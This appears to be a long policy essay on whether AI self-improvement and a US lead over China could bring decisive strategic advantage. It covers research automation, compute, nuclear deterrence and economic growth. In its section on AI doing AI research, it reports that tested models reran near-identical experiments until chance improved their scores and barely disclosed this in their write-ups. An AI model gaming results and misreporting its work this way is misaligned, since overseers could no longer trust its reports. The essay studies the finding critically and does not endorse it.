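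His best evidence that new ideas get harder to find comes from economists who studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. But over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip grew about a millionfold. If chips could have done the research, the supply of researchers would have grown far faster than the need for them. This counterargument is stronger for software than for chips, because progress in chips also required ever more expensive factories.

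Thorstad also notes that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. Whether gains look linear depends on the scale. As Ord points out, chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player whose rating rises linearly has exponentially improving odds against a fixed opponent. The same caution applies to METR's time horizons, because a model that became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests would have an infinite time horizon but could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

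AI researchers have long been divided. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The typical answer gave the argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct, as in the team's earlier surveys going back to 2016. Thorstad is right that Good had no basis for "unquestionably". But his evidence doesn't establish that k is below 1 for software, and since he wrote, AI has begun to do enough of the research to allow a more direct test.

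### AI research by AI in 2026

AI is already useful for AI research, but much more for some tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs in October, but at only 25 per cent of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and those tasks may not be typical of their work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

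In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI researchers tested whether a model could make a discovery by itself. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline, giving each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15 per cent after the researchers excluded illegitimate gains and allowed for Sol's method making training much slower. Fable 5 found no useful improvement.

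Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned it. People would have to check everything the models reported, which would reduce the time saved. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method during training but still didn't match it, so carrying out the right idea was difficult too.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

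The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault, though most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. Their research judgment was poor. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. A second trial on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost all the same failures.

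Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The weakness might also disappear. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts found, and if their verdicts are reliable, developers could use them to train agents to do better research. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers can recognise a good one.

Such failures are compatible with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving a score that a program can check. Agents are much better at improving such scores. Prime Intellect let agents experiment on training methods without internet access, and found that the best runs combined ingredients similar to known ones and that none produced a fundamentally new method.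 AI could therefore speed up progress considerably without producing original ideas, at least until it has used up the known ones.

The doubling is uncertain. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that their estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include models from other companies. METR's staff found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra says a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. A company that doubles its pace once and then holds it steady has gained a great deal without starting an explosion. To tell a one-time gain from an explosion, outsiders would need to see whether each improvement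 in AI makes the next one come sooner, and much of the relevant evidence is secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the pace of research may not matter most. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, because they have to change how they work before they can use AI well. All three also worked on the study of open-ended research, so the two publications are not independent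 support for the chasm.

The argument about slow adoption is strongest for hospitals, courts and ministries, which change slowly whatever AI can do. It is weaker for an AI company that uses its own models to write code, because the company can adopt each new model immediately and has a strong incentive to do so. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a few laboratories while most of the economy hardly changed.

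### How the speed of the loop changes the value of a lead

The same lead in months can produce very different gaps in capability, depending on k. Suppose two countries follow the growth equation with c = 1 and the same initial capability, but one starts six months later. With k = 1.5, the leader is 2.25 times as capable as the follower one year after the leader starts, and 36 times as capable after 1.9 years. With k = 1, the ratio stays at about 1.65 for as long as growth continues. With k = 0.5, the ratio falls from 1.44 after one year to 1.09 after ten.

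A strategist who expects k to stay above 1 for a long time will therefore value even a few months' lead. Ord likewise thinks self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If growth is slower, the rival has time to buy chips, train researchers and copy what works.

Even a fast explosion may give the leader only a short period of superiority. If both countries eventually reach the same ceiling, a follower that is six months behind will catch up six months after the leader gets there, unless the leader uses that time to stop it. Ord notes that explosions might instead stop at different levels, depending on the limits each system runs into, and the gap could then last. A lead in software is also less decisive if further progress needs new chips and factories, because a country with more industrial capacity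 could then overtake the leader.

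## What a national lead in AI is and how long it can last

Premise 2 is that a country can gain a lead in AI and keep it long enough to matter. A lead here means the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability, usually counted in months. Who leads, and by how much, depends on which capability is measured, because two countries can each be ahead in different ones.

### Four kinds of lead

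A country can lead in AI by having the best model, the most compute, the widest use of AI at home or the largest share of AI use abroad. The United States has the best model and the most compute. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes American strategy as a bet that frontier capability brings lasting advantage, and Chinese strategy as a bet that cheap models and fast adoption will matter more.

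Countries' domestic use of AI is hard to compare. Alvin Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations and that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users. Neither figure measures how much work AI does in the Chinese economy, and many industrial robots run on fixed programs rather than AI.

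Whether Chinese or American models lead in use abroad depends on the measure. According to Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), Chinese models made up about 41 per cent of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main library of open models, but ChatGPT was still far ahead among consumers worldwide. Graylin notes that in April 2026, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. That ranking doesn't count use by large firms that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

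Different countries can hold the four leads at the same time. Suppose an American company builds the world's best model and lets only selected partners use it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A Chinese rival is eight months behind, but its model runs in half of China's factories and, because the weights are free, in ministries across Africa. The rival trained it on American chips in a Malaysian data centre. The United States then has the best model, while China has the widest use at home and the largest share abroad. The United States leads in compute if chips are counted by designer, Malaysia if they are counted by location, and China if they are counted by user.

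Which of these leads matters depends on what a country wants to achieve. Having the best model helps most with being first to find flaws in a rival's software. Wide use at home raises industrial output, and wide use abroad helps a country set technical standards.

### When companies own the lead

American companies pay for nearly all of the American lead. According to Segal, the federal government invested $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment was more than $109 billion in 2024.

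A government may have little control over a lead that it counts as its own, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed in late 2025 and early 2026. They disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon punished Anthropic by declaring it a supply chain risk, while the government was still relying on Anthropic's Claude to support American military operations in Iran.

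Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party is clearly in command of Chinese firms, and he counts the stability of that relationship as one of China's advantages. Graylin agrees that the state can direct companies when it sees a critical national interest, but describes them as fierce competitors that seldom coordinate. He says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025, which would have limited how far the party could direct the company towards them.

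A national lead can also depend on one or two firms. When the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The United States was still ahead of China that week because of models from other American firms.

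### What a lead of some months is worth

If an ability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader 2^(L/D) times as capable on that measure. The time horizons METR measures used to double about every seven months, and more recently doubled every 3.6 months.

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 8 months | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
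| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 102 times | 11 times |

A follower can therefore fall further behind in capability even if its lag in time stays the same. If it always needs eight months to copy the leader, and progress speeds up from the slower rate to the faster one, the capability gap grows from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 4.7.

But a model with ten times the time horizon does not make a country ten times as powerful, because longer tasks are not always more valuable. Whether a model can do a task at all may also matter more than how far ahead it is. A small difference in ability is decisive if only one country's model can break into a power company's network, but adds little if both can. A country also needs compute to run its models. On short, routine tasks that both models can do, a country running ten times as many copies of the weaker model will get more work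 done.

### How far ahead the United States is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, whose index combines many tests of capability. In its data, which run to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. On the same index, open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

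NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found a larger gap, putting that model about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only two months. NIST used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

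Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent on a well-known set of science questions, against 96 for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of translating code between programming languages, it scored 44 against 78. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a similar pattern, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide to performance on new tasks. NIST is part of a government with a stake in the result, but its testers committed to the set of benchmarks before seeing the scores.

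*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurement. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a public closed model first scored at least as well. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew only because time passed. It was 52 days when Moonshot announced the model, 12 days before releasing the weights. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China led in open-weight models by about three months.

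Raschka's lag measures how long ago the leader passed the point where the follower is now. Strategists use "lead" to mean the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present position, which nobody can measure until the follower gets there. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company holds its best model back for six months and a Chinese company releases its own immediately, the true gap is six months wider than the public one.

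Graylin puts the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a 2.7 per cent difference between the top American and Chinese models, and called this near parity. A small difference in scores can still correspond to a lag of many months, because two models that answer nearly every question in a test will score about the same even if one can do much harder tasks.

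The lag also varies by skill. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese open models were as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a similar lag for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. A wide gap in scores can amount to a lag of only a few months. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in American and British government tests of hacking ability, while top American models averaged 76.2 (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Its successor, unveiled in October, did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, an American model from June (AISI, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*). These results suggest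 that the lag in hacking has broadly held, even as open models have improved.

In late 2026, the best public Chinese models probably trail American models by three to eight months, and by more on tasks that nobody trained them for. Anthropic wants a much larger lead. Its policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), says the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon. In Epoch AI's data, the widest gap since 2023 only just reached 12 months.

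### How much compute each side has

The lead in compute is larger, but estimates vary widely. Segal puts the US share of the world's AI chip cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, a fivefold lead. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, so Nvidia's lead grows from 25-fold to 50-fold. In another study Anthropic cites, the United States has about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls.

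These figures measure different things. Segal's is a share of installed chips, and many of the chips in China came from Nvidia. The Huawei comparison covers new production by one company in each country. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent abroad, and chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The 11-fold advantage is a forecast that depends on a policy Anthropic was advocating.

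Anthropic's figures have also varied. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many. Together, these figures imply a ratio of 400 to one, 16 times the ratio in the paper Anthropic published five months later. Chhabra compared only the best chips, which may explain part of the difference.

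A rough calculation can convert a lead in compute into a lead in time. Suppose the compute behind the best models grows fivefold each year, and nothing else affects their quality. A country with a fifth of the leader's compute is then one year behind. At a ratio of 11 to one, the gap is about 18 months, in the middle of Anthropic's target range, and at 25 to one it is two years. Chinese companies were less than a year behind in most of the measurements above, so they must be making up for some of the missing compute in other ways.

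Electricity could also narrow the gap, because American companies can't use chips they don't have the power to run. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and Chhabra warns that a shortage of power could hold back American data centres.

### What lengthens a lead and what shortens it

Export controls exploit a bottleneck in chip manufacturing. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits using light with a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it can't legally sell them to China. Chinese factories struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers as a result, and American rules limit which chips China can buy instead.

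Compute can also add to a lead indirectly. Anthropic argues that companies with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner. If so, a shortage of chips for experiments, which could slow an intelligence explosion, would slow the follower more than the leader.

Graylin objects that the gap narrowed in the same years that Washington tightened the controls. This timing weakens the claim that the controls have been a great success, but it does not show that they failed, because the gap might have closed completely without them. Chinese executives themselves say that a lack of chips is holding them back.

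The controls had a large gap when Anthropic published its paper in May 2026, because American law restricted the sale of chips but not the rental of chips in other countries. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres. It urged the US government to close the gap and spend more on enforcement.

Without rented chips, a Chinese company might release major models less often, which would widen the average American lead even if each new model were as good as before. If every release starts two months behind the frontier and releases are six months apart, the lag grows from two months to eight between releases and averages five. Releasing every 12 months instead would let it grow to 14 months and raise the average to eight. Other Chinese companies would release models in some of the intervals, unless they lost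 their chips too. Some smuggling will also continue. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

Distillation lets a company that is short of compute copy the results of a stronger model. The company sends that model a large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. Anthropic says Chinese companies have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this on a large scale, and that distillation and evasion of the chip controls are the two main reasons they have stayed close. Anthropic is one of the companies being copied, so it has good evidence about this but also a commercial interest in it.

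Graylin replies that nearly all AI companies distil one another's models, and that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. The publication share shows that China could innovate without copying, but not how much of a particular model came from copying. Distillation alone is a better way to catch up than to overtake, because the copied answers come from the model that is ahead.

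Theft of a model's weights would shorten a lead faster than anything else, because the thief would get the whole system at once. Ideas also spread legally between the United States and China, in both directions, through published papers and researchers who change jobs. The American company Cursor built a coding model by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Graylin expects most advances in Chinese open models to end up in American ones.

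Secrecy slows all of this. If a company keeps its best model private, rivals can't train their own models on its answers, but the company gives up revenue and customers. A government that wants its country to have both the best model and the most users abroad must therefore decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### Whether invention or diffusion decides

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks history doesn't support the emphasis on invention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have risen more by spreading technologies through their economies (diffusion) than by inventing them or dominating the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain because American firms in many industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts,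 and American schools trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States gained more from computers because more of its economy used them.

On this theory, a country's lead depends on how many competent engineers it has to fit AI into its factories, hospitals and offices over several decades. Graylin reaches a similar conclusion and thinks it favours China, but Ding's own work gives that view less support. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), he found that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and warned that looking only at its inventions would lead people to overestimate China.

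The main reply is that AI may spread much faster than machine tools or electricity did. Rebuilding factories around electric motors took decades, but a new model can reach any office with an internet connection on the day of its release. AI might also do the work of the engineers whose scarcity slowed diffusion in Ding's examples. Anthropic expects a regime to field a new military capability "in weeks, not years".

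Armed forces have not moved that fast so far. Graylin says that certifying a model for classified American use can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that planners of the operations in Iran used a 20-month-old version of Claude.

The dispute turns on how long adoption takes compared with the lead in models:

lead in use = lead in models + follower's adoption delay − leader's adoption delay

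Suppose the United States is eight months ahead in models, but its industries take ten years to adopt a new model and China's take eight. Chinese industries would then be using a comparable model 16 months before American ones. If AI cut both delays to a tenth of their length, American industries would be ahead by between five and six months. A few months' lead in models therefore matters most to hackers and AI researchers, who can use new models at once, and least to hospitals and heavy industry, which adopt them slowly.

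## Whether a lead could give one state decisive power over the others

The mild form of premise 3, that a lead in AI brings more income and better weapons, is easy to accept. The strong form is that the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

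Bostrom's definition is about what a state could do, whether or not it chooses to. It requires much more than military superiority (being likely to win most battles), hegemony (setting rules that most other countries find it worthwhile to follow) or bargaining leverage (being able to win concessions by offering or withholding something, such as advanced chips). The United States is vastly stronger than North Korea, leads the alliances that surround it and has imposed sanctions on it for decades. But it still can't safely remove the North Korean government or make it give up its nuclear weapons, both of which it could do if it had a decisive strategic advantage.

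A rival might fear something short of world domination. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* calls China "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has lost power or the country is no longer a great power. An American government might do that to China without being able to rule India or Brazil. IAPS also points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme, because the size of the gap in capability matters more than who is first.

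### How superintelligence might win a war

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the strongest military claims. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show how much a technological lead matters, he cites the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, which he puts 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

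Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. The arithmetic roughly works if a decade brings a century's progress. Each year of lead would then equal ten years of technological progress, so two or three years would match the coalition's advantage. But American companies probably lead by only three to eight months today, which would equal two and a half to seven years of progress. Aschenbrenner thinks months could still be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because the leader might have substantially superhuman AI while its rival's was still roughly human-level.

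The coalition had also already fielded its better weapons. A drone swarm designed by an AI would first have to be procured, manufactured and trained with. As with adoption in industry, a country that fields new weapons more slowly than its rival could lose its whole lead. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories too, and would produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

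The more serious problem with the comparison is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would be decisive even against a nuclear-armed country.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, which Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described to 80,000 Hours as the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is very unlikely to take this ability away. His chapter, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

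Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side losing on the battlefield can keep bidding, and will probably outbid the attacker if its survival is at stake. This is why North Korea, with 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, is safe from invasion. To escape the auction, a state leading in AI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

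Hacking alone probably can't eliminate a rival's nuclear deterrent. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that warheads are simple devices that can't be hacked directly because they aren't connected to networks. An attacker might disable the systems that transmit launch orders, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons physically. Even Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, doubts that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, although he thinks AI could confuse or delay them.

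Finding the weapons is a more plausible route. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that locate the quietest submarines, and mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces from inside a rival's territory. Pimpale writes that radar satellites can sometimes detect the wakes of moving submarines, and that satellites with lasers could detect stationary ones at depths of up to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, because satellites would see it only now and then. The same radar could find truck-mounted missile launchers.

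Fearon replies that thousands of uncertain steps would all have to succeed at once, in an operation nobody can rehearse. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying any one of them. The attacker destroys all 100 only 37 per cent of the time. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9 per cent, the attacker destroys all 100 of them 90 per cent of the time.

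Missile defence makes the attacker's task easier because it can intercept missiles that survive the first strike. If a shield stops nine out of ten surviving missiles, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher avoids all retaliation about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent without the shield. But if the true chance against each launcher is 90 per cent, the figure falls back to 37 per cent even with the shield, and the attacker can't find out the true chance beforehand. These figures also hold only if failures are independent, and one software error could spare every launcher. A single missed submarine could fire hundreds of warheads.

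Missile defense has always been unaffordable. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always build more missiles than the defender can afford to stop. He argues that AI could reverse this by doing most of the design, engineering and paperwork, which would make interceptors cheaper. If they cost $100,000 each, the defender would win the spending contest.

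That example needs interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. His evidence for a tenfold cut is also incomplete. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he cites, research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. The remaining savings would have to come from manufacturing and components. Pimpale gives one example that supports his prediction, a navigation device for satellites that can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

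A threatened country would also respond. It could add decoys, put missile submarines in large lakes or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities, and Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Goldstein and Salib mention more desperate measures, such as rigging an arsenal to launch automatically or threatening to set off a hidden stockpile large enough to wreck the climate. They warn that such steps would greatly raise the risk of an accidental launch. Pimpale replies that a country behind in AI might pay more for each new silo than the leader pays to neutralise it. That country would then have to negotiate, or sabotage the leader's AI projects, before the gap grew too large.

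People have predicted the end of deterrence before. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending. No country has attempted a disarming strike since. This suggests that leaders want more certainty than they can get from calculating that a strike would succeed, though the scholars may still have been right about what was technically possible.

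Aschenbrenner can always answer that superintelligence would invent weapons nobody has thought of. Fearon concedes that he can't rule this out, and that an AI able to control leaders' minds would defeat any deterrent. But he argues that if AI confers godlike powers, racing to get them first makes little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. A commenter on the post who had studied the question put the chance at under 10 per cent, because hardly any of the proposed capabilities would reliably defeat a second strike. The commenter also thought it would be very hard for AI to surpass the best human hackers, which looks less convincing now that Anthropic's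 Mythos has shown how well AI can find software vulnerabilities. The second-strike argument is stronger and doesn't depend on hacking. Both estimates assume that only one country has superintelligence, a situation that might last only a few months if its rivals stay as close as they are now.

Even if deterrence holds, a leader could gain a lot. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons don't deter attacks on places their owners wouldn't risk annihilation to defend. They think that if the United States lost the AI race, it would lose the power to police the world but could still protect its own territory. China might then be able to expand in the South China Sea. Fearon also thinks AI could help China seize territory in some cases, but he expects better sensors and targeting to favour defenders overall, since attackers have to cross open ground.

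Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Some rely on an ally's and have to trust that the ally would risk its own cities to defend them. An AI leader could therefore gain nearly decisive power over many middle powers, even while its main rival could still deter it with nuclear weapons.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might also become dominant without a war, by growing much faster than everyone else. Suppose a country with 25 per cent of world output starts growing by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. After ten years it would produce about 77 per cent of world output. But if the rest of the world also reaches 30 per cent growth after two years, the leader's share would stop rising at about 35 per cent.

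| How long the leader grows alone | Its share after ten years |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 28 per cent |
| 2 years | 35 per cent |
| 5 years | 52 per cent |
| 10 years | 77 per cent |

These shares are the same whether the fast growth starts in 2028 or 2038. They depend far more on how long only the leader grows that fast. An eight-month head start, about the most that American companies have today, adds three percentage points.

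The assumed growth rate matters too. White House economists write in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI able to do all human tasks would bring explosive growth. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much. A simulation by RAND suggests that an economy that adopted AI agents might grow 3.8 percentage points faster. With that advantage, the leader would have only 32 per cent of world output after ten years, even if nobody else got the technology.

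Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a lead might widen by itself. Once AI and robots can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. In the simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the larger economy always grows faster. If two blocs begin with 60 and 40 per cent of world output, then by the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only two and a half times, and the larger has 86 per cent of world output. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 per cent.

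Countries that trade with one another can grow as a single, larger economy. If the United States has 25 per cent of world output and the other countries trade among themselves, they form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Forethought considers it plausible that whichever country leads in AGI could reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

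The main obstacle is that followers can copy what the leader has to discover. They can take apart any robot they buy and distil any AI they can use. Forethought also expects American AI companies to sell their services wherever there are factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. An American system might direct workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks this would most likely be done by an American-led bloc extending today's chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

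Such a lead would still end once technology reached its limits and the followers caught up. Forethought suggests that a country could make its dominance permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured 90 per cent of the rest would remain dominant after its technological advantage had gone. Other countries would anticipate this and might prevent it.

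Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulated competition between two blocs 4,000 times, drawing uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. About 20 per cent of runs had conditions under which the gap would eventually close. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years.

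As Sytsma says, these percentages are not forecasts. They depend heavily on the choice of ranges. The number that determines whether a technological lead reinforces itself was equally likely to take any value from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Sytsma's results imply that roughly 78 per cent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. The length of the head start mattered much less. With fast investment, extending it from three months to 24 raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent. In this model, a lead lasts mainly because it reinforces itself, and a long head start without that feedback usually fades or stays modest.

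Sytsma distinguishes economic dominance from the power to coerce. Fearon goes further and argues that no amount of wealth lets a country conquer a nuclear-armed one. But enough wealth could make missile defence affordable. If every country spends the same share of output on arms, one with 77 per cent of world output can spend about $3.40 for every dollar spent by the rest of the world combined. It still couldn't afford $10 of interceptors for every $1 of missiles. A country with a hundred times its rival's income easily could, even if AI had made interceptors no cheaper. The rival could still turn to smuggled bombs or torpedoes.

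### Why power would not follow automatically

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A country would have to use AGI for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that might sometimes fail.

Stokes identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

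- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information people receive around the world
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- the political effects that follow from all this.

Advocates of racing concentrate on growth and weapons as routes to dominance. Fearon considers it fanciful that a state could also gain dominance by using AI to persuade most of a rival's population of anything. He expects AI propaganda to make people more divided and less trusting, which could weaken the leading country as much as its rival.

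The last two mechanisms could easily reduce the leader's power. The country with the most advanced AI may be the first to lose control of it or to face mass unemployment. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects so that American society stays cohesive. Stokes also advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a country that comes second can still recover.

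### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest historical test is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, in August 1949. For part of that time, the United States also produced roughly half of the world's manufactured goods. Its large lead in both weapons and industry lasted much longer than the lead its companies now have in AI.

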